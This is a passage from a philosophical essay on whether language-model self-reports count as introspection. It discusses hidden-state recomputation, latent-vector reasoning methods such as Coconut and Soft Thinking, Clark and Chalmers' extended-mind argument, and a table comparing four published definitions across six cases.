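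The commenter's second reason holds under certain conditions. In an ordinary forward pass, the hidden state at layer $\ℓ$ and token $t$ is a function of the weights $\theta$ and all the tokens so far:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

Running a text again reproduces the same hidden state only if every earlier token is still there. When an API removes the concealed lines, the state at 408 is computed from a shorter text and is no longer the same. Concept injection also prevents the state from being reproduced, because the experimenter adds a vector that the transcript does not record. In the cache-injection experiments, running the text again would have erased the injected concept, which survived only in the stored keys and values.

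Under a strict reading of Lindsey's internality requirement, whether a report is allowed can depend on whether the software stores a state or recomputes it. Anthropic lets developers cache a conversation for five minutes or an hour. Suppose that the cache holds keys and values, including those from the model's own reply. If the user asks about the sum after four minutes, the model can draw on the original results. If she asks the next morning, the network recomputes them, and the original pass can influence the new reply only through the tokens it produced. The strict reading would then allow a report about the original state after four minutes but exclude it the next morning, even if the two reports were word for word the same.

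A defender of the requirement could say that the recomputed states are also the model's own, and that the model can draw on them internally when it makes a report. The model would be introspecting on how it now represents the earlier text. It would only be inferring what it represented yesterday, though the inference would be safe as long as the text and the weights had not changed.

Anyone with a model's weights and the full transcript, including the concealed text, can reconstruct its activations afterwards, apart from rounding differences and any injected vectors, so an observer doesn't need to record them at the time. Nobody can reconstruct a person's brain activity this way. The observer also has access to more than the model does, including the last-layer results, which later passes can't read directly.

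A model's hidden states are not private from an observer who can reconstruct them, though the model may still be better placed to interpret them. With hosted models such as Claude, only the company can reconstruct them.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Researchers have built models that reason over many steps without writing anything down. Normally, the last hidden state $h_t$ leads to a token $x_t$, and that token's embedding $E(x_t)$ goes into the next pass. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) left out the middle of this process in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, called Coconut, feeds the last hidden state straight back as the next input:

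$$\text{ordinary: } e_{t+1} = E(x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } e_{t+1} = h_t$$

The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Training began with written solutions. Vectors then replaced the first step of each solution, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering directly. On logic puzzles that required searching through many connected statements, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

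Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written word commits the model to one. In one problem, the answer was 3 × 3 × 60. When they translated the first vector into likely tokens, 180 (3 × 60) and 9 (3 × 3), the two products the model might have calculated first, both ranked near the top.

Coconut is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods have varied the idea. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues describe a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. *Soft Thinking* (2025) feeds the network a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

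$$e_{t+1} = \sum_i p_i\, E(i)$$

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds random noise to such mixtures of tokens so that a model can try different lines of reasoning during training. Its models did best when they trained with mixtures and then answered questions using ordinary tokens. Claude and OpenAI's models still reason in tokens, according to their documentation, and customers pay per token.

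Internality is a much less useful requirement for a model like Coconut. Suppose that such a model computes 17 × 24 by carrying 340 in one vector and 68 in the next, and then tells the user that it multiplied 17 by 20 first. It sampled no tokens during the calculation, so a report that depends on those vectors reaches them internally and meets the requirement. If the model had written "340" in concealed text and read it back, the same report would fail. Yet the vector and the written number serve the same purpose in the calculation, and both enter the next forward pass as input to the first layer.

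Vectors also remove the depth limit that applies to filler tokens. Because each vector is fed back in at the first layer, a model can carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing anything. A model that detected something odd about its own state could then reason to a diagnosis, and both the initial observation and the diagnosis could satisfy internality.

Soft Thinking makes the boundary harder to draw because it feeds the model a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings instead of a sampled token. If the model gives the token 340 a probability of 99.9%, the mixture is almost identical to that token's embedding. A definition that excludes reports based on sampled tokens would still, strictly speaking, accept a report based on the mixture, even though the network receives practically the same numbers in both cases.

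Lindsey's other formulation excludes reports whose content someone could infer from the model's outputs, so it depends on how easily others can read the intermediate steps. Anyone can read a written 340, but reading a vector normally takes access to the network. However, a developer could choose to display a log of the mixture's probabilities, which would be almost as easy to read as text. This dependence on what others can read brings the formulation close to Song and colleagues' comparison with a third party.

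Lindsey's other criteria still apply. A model can use a vector that carries 340 without representing it as a step in its own reasoning. The vectors may also affect the answer less than they appear to. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers. If so, a model could describe its vectors accurately and by an internal route, and still be wrong about what produced the answer.

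The forum writer's original objection would be correct for the noisy mixtures. The transcript does not record the noise, so running the model on it again produces different states. The earlier states are lost unless someone has saved the vectors or the noise.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Comșa and Shanahan cite in their footnote, Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum in New York, he finds its address on 53rd Street in his notebook and sets off. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, thinks for a moment and recalls the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked in his notebook, because the notebook serves the same function as Inga's memory.

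Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. They count what is in Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can get at the information easily and trusts it without checking. They add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down.

Within a single response, concealed reasoning text meets some of these conditions better than the notebook does. Otto has to decide to open his notebook, whereas every forward pass can read the earlier tokens. The text fits the condition of trust less well, since models often check what they have written and abandon it. Between turns, the fit depends on the settings described above. If the API removes old reasoning, the model can no longer read it, just as Otto could not read pages torn out of his notebook.

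Otto's case also assumes that nobody has tampered with the notebook. Anthropic attaches an encrypted signature to each block of reasoning, which the API uses to verify that Claude produced it. On some recent models, the API also checks that the earlier conversation has not changed. Anthropic says this second check guards against replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. Both checks make it harder for outsiders to plant false entries. But an operator who runs an open-weight model can insert any reasoning, and the model will read it as its own.

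Comșa and Shanahan do not claim that reasoning text is part of a model's mind, but the extended mind argument could give them a better reason to call the text internal than its being hidden from the user. On that argument, Otto's notebook remains part of his mind even if his sister reads it, so reasoning text could likewise remain internal when the user sees it. Comșa and Shanahan also imagine a model that estimates its own uncertainty by generating several answers hidden from the user and measuring how similar they are, perhaps by running a short program. On the extended view, the hidden answers and the program could be part of the system that introspects.

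The standard objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They argue that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it, and joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also say that mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in a notebook mean something only because people use them that way. Applied to a language model, this second argument would exclude reasoning text from the model's mental states, because the text consists of ordinary words with public meanings. But it's controversial whether a network's activations have meaning in their own right. If they don't, the objection leaves the model with no mental states to introspect on.

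Another objection is that Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga's access to her memory is more direct. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes Otto ends at his skin. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information flows within that system when he reads it. A defender of concealed reasoning could likewise argue that information flows within one system when a model reads back its tokens.

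Even if this reply succeeds, reading the notebook is not introspection. When Otto reads "53rd Street", he learns about the museum. To introspect, he would have to learn something about himself, such as that he believes the museum is there, but his sister could also learn that by reading over his shoulder. A commenter in another forum discussion made a similar point about diaries. Reading an old entry may tell you that you must have been sad when you wrote it, but that is different from remembering the sadness. The extended-mind argument can therefore support the claim that the text is internal, but not the claim that Otto has privileged access to it.

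### Four definitions applied to six cases

The table assumes the model's report is accurate in each case. "As worded" means the published definition seems to count the report as introspection, although its proponents might not want it to.

| Case | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Binder and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature judged from text the user sees | Yes | No | Yes, as worded | No |
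| Temperature judged from concealed text | Yes | No | Yes, as worded | No |
| Recall of reasoning still in the context | Probably | Depends on the third party | Yes, as worded | No |
| Recall after the reasoning has gone | Usually not | No | Possibly | No |
| Self-prediction without written reasoning | Yes, if the model simulates its answer | Disputed | Yes | No, as a rule |
| Detection of an injected concept | Yes | Depends on the third party's tools | Yes, as worded | Yes, with one criterion in doubt |

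Binder and colleagues' column contains so many yeses because, under their definition, the other model, M2, doesn't see anything M1 has written since its training. M1 can therefore do better than M2 by reading its own sentence about elephants or its own concealed arithmetic. If M2 received that text too, the first three answers would probably change to no.

Concealing the text does not change the verdicts on temperature reached by Comșa and Shanahan and by Song and colleagues. No model in Song and colleagues' experiment beat chance, so Aoki and colleagues misdescribe the evidence behind that verdict when they write that an outside model can infer the temperature from the text. Users can't repeat the test on current Claude models, because the API rejects any temperature other than the default. A model could learn a fixed value like that in training, so a correct report would not show that the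 temperature had influenced it.

For retained reasoning, Comșa and Shanahan's answer is only "probably" because the report refers to an earlier turn and they would have to count the concealed line as an internal state. Song and colleagues' answer depends on whether the third party is the user or the developer.

Once the reasoning is gone, a correct report is usually a guess, which fails Comșa and Shanahan's causal condition. The model that works backwards from 418 is an exception, because its mistake caused the visible answer, which led to the report. Song and colleagues' definition still excludes this case, because anyone could make the same inference. Binder and colleagues' definition might count a guess that looks lucky if M1 can predict its own habits better than M2 can. M1 could then describe how it usually multiplies without being able to tell how it multiplied this time.

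Self-prediction divides the definitions differently. Comșa and Shanahan require an internal state to cause an accurate report, which happens if the network computes a provisional answer in its early layers and uses it for the forecast. Song and colleagues' entry is disputed because it depends on whether the third party may run the model. Binder and colleagues' own "yes" would be in doubt if similarity explained the advantage, as Song, Mahowald and Hu suspect. Lindsey would call most self-prediction self-modelling, but could make an exception if the model represented its provisional answer as something it was computing now.

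An injected concept leaves no trace in the text before the model replies, so observers who can read only the transcript have no evidence of it. An observer who can read the activations might beat Claude Opus 4.1's 20% detection rate with a simple check for unusual activations, which takes much less computation than a forward pass. Whether the model's report counts as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition therefore depends on whether the third party may use such a check, and on whether knowing what to look for is "special knowledge".

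The open question about Lindsey's experiments is whether they show metacognitive representation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the argument, in his favour, that the vector for a concept such as bread has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection, so the model can't just translate one into the other. It also mentions a test in which a model detected injections more often than chance without having to answer yes or no, which makes a bias towards "yes" a less likely explanation. Neither point meets Singh and colleagues' second-order requirement.
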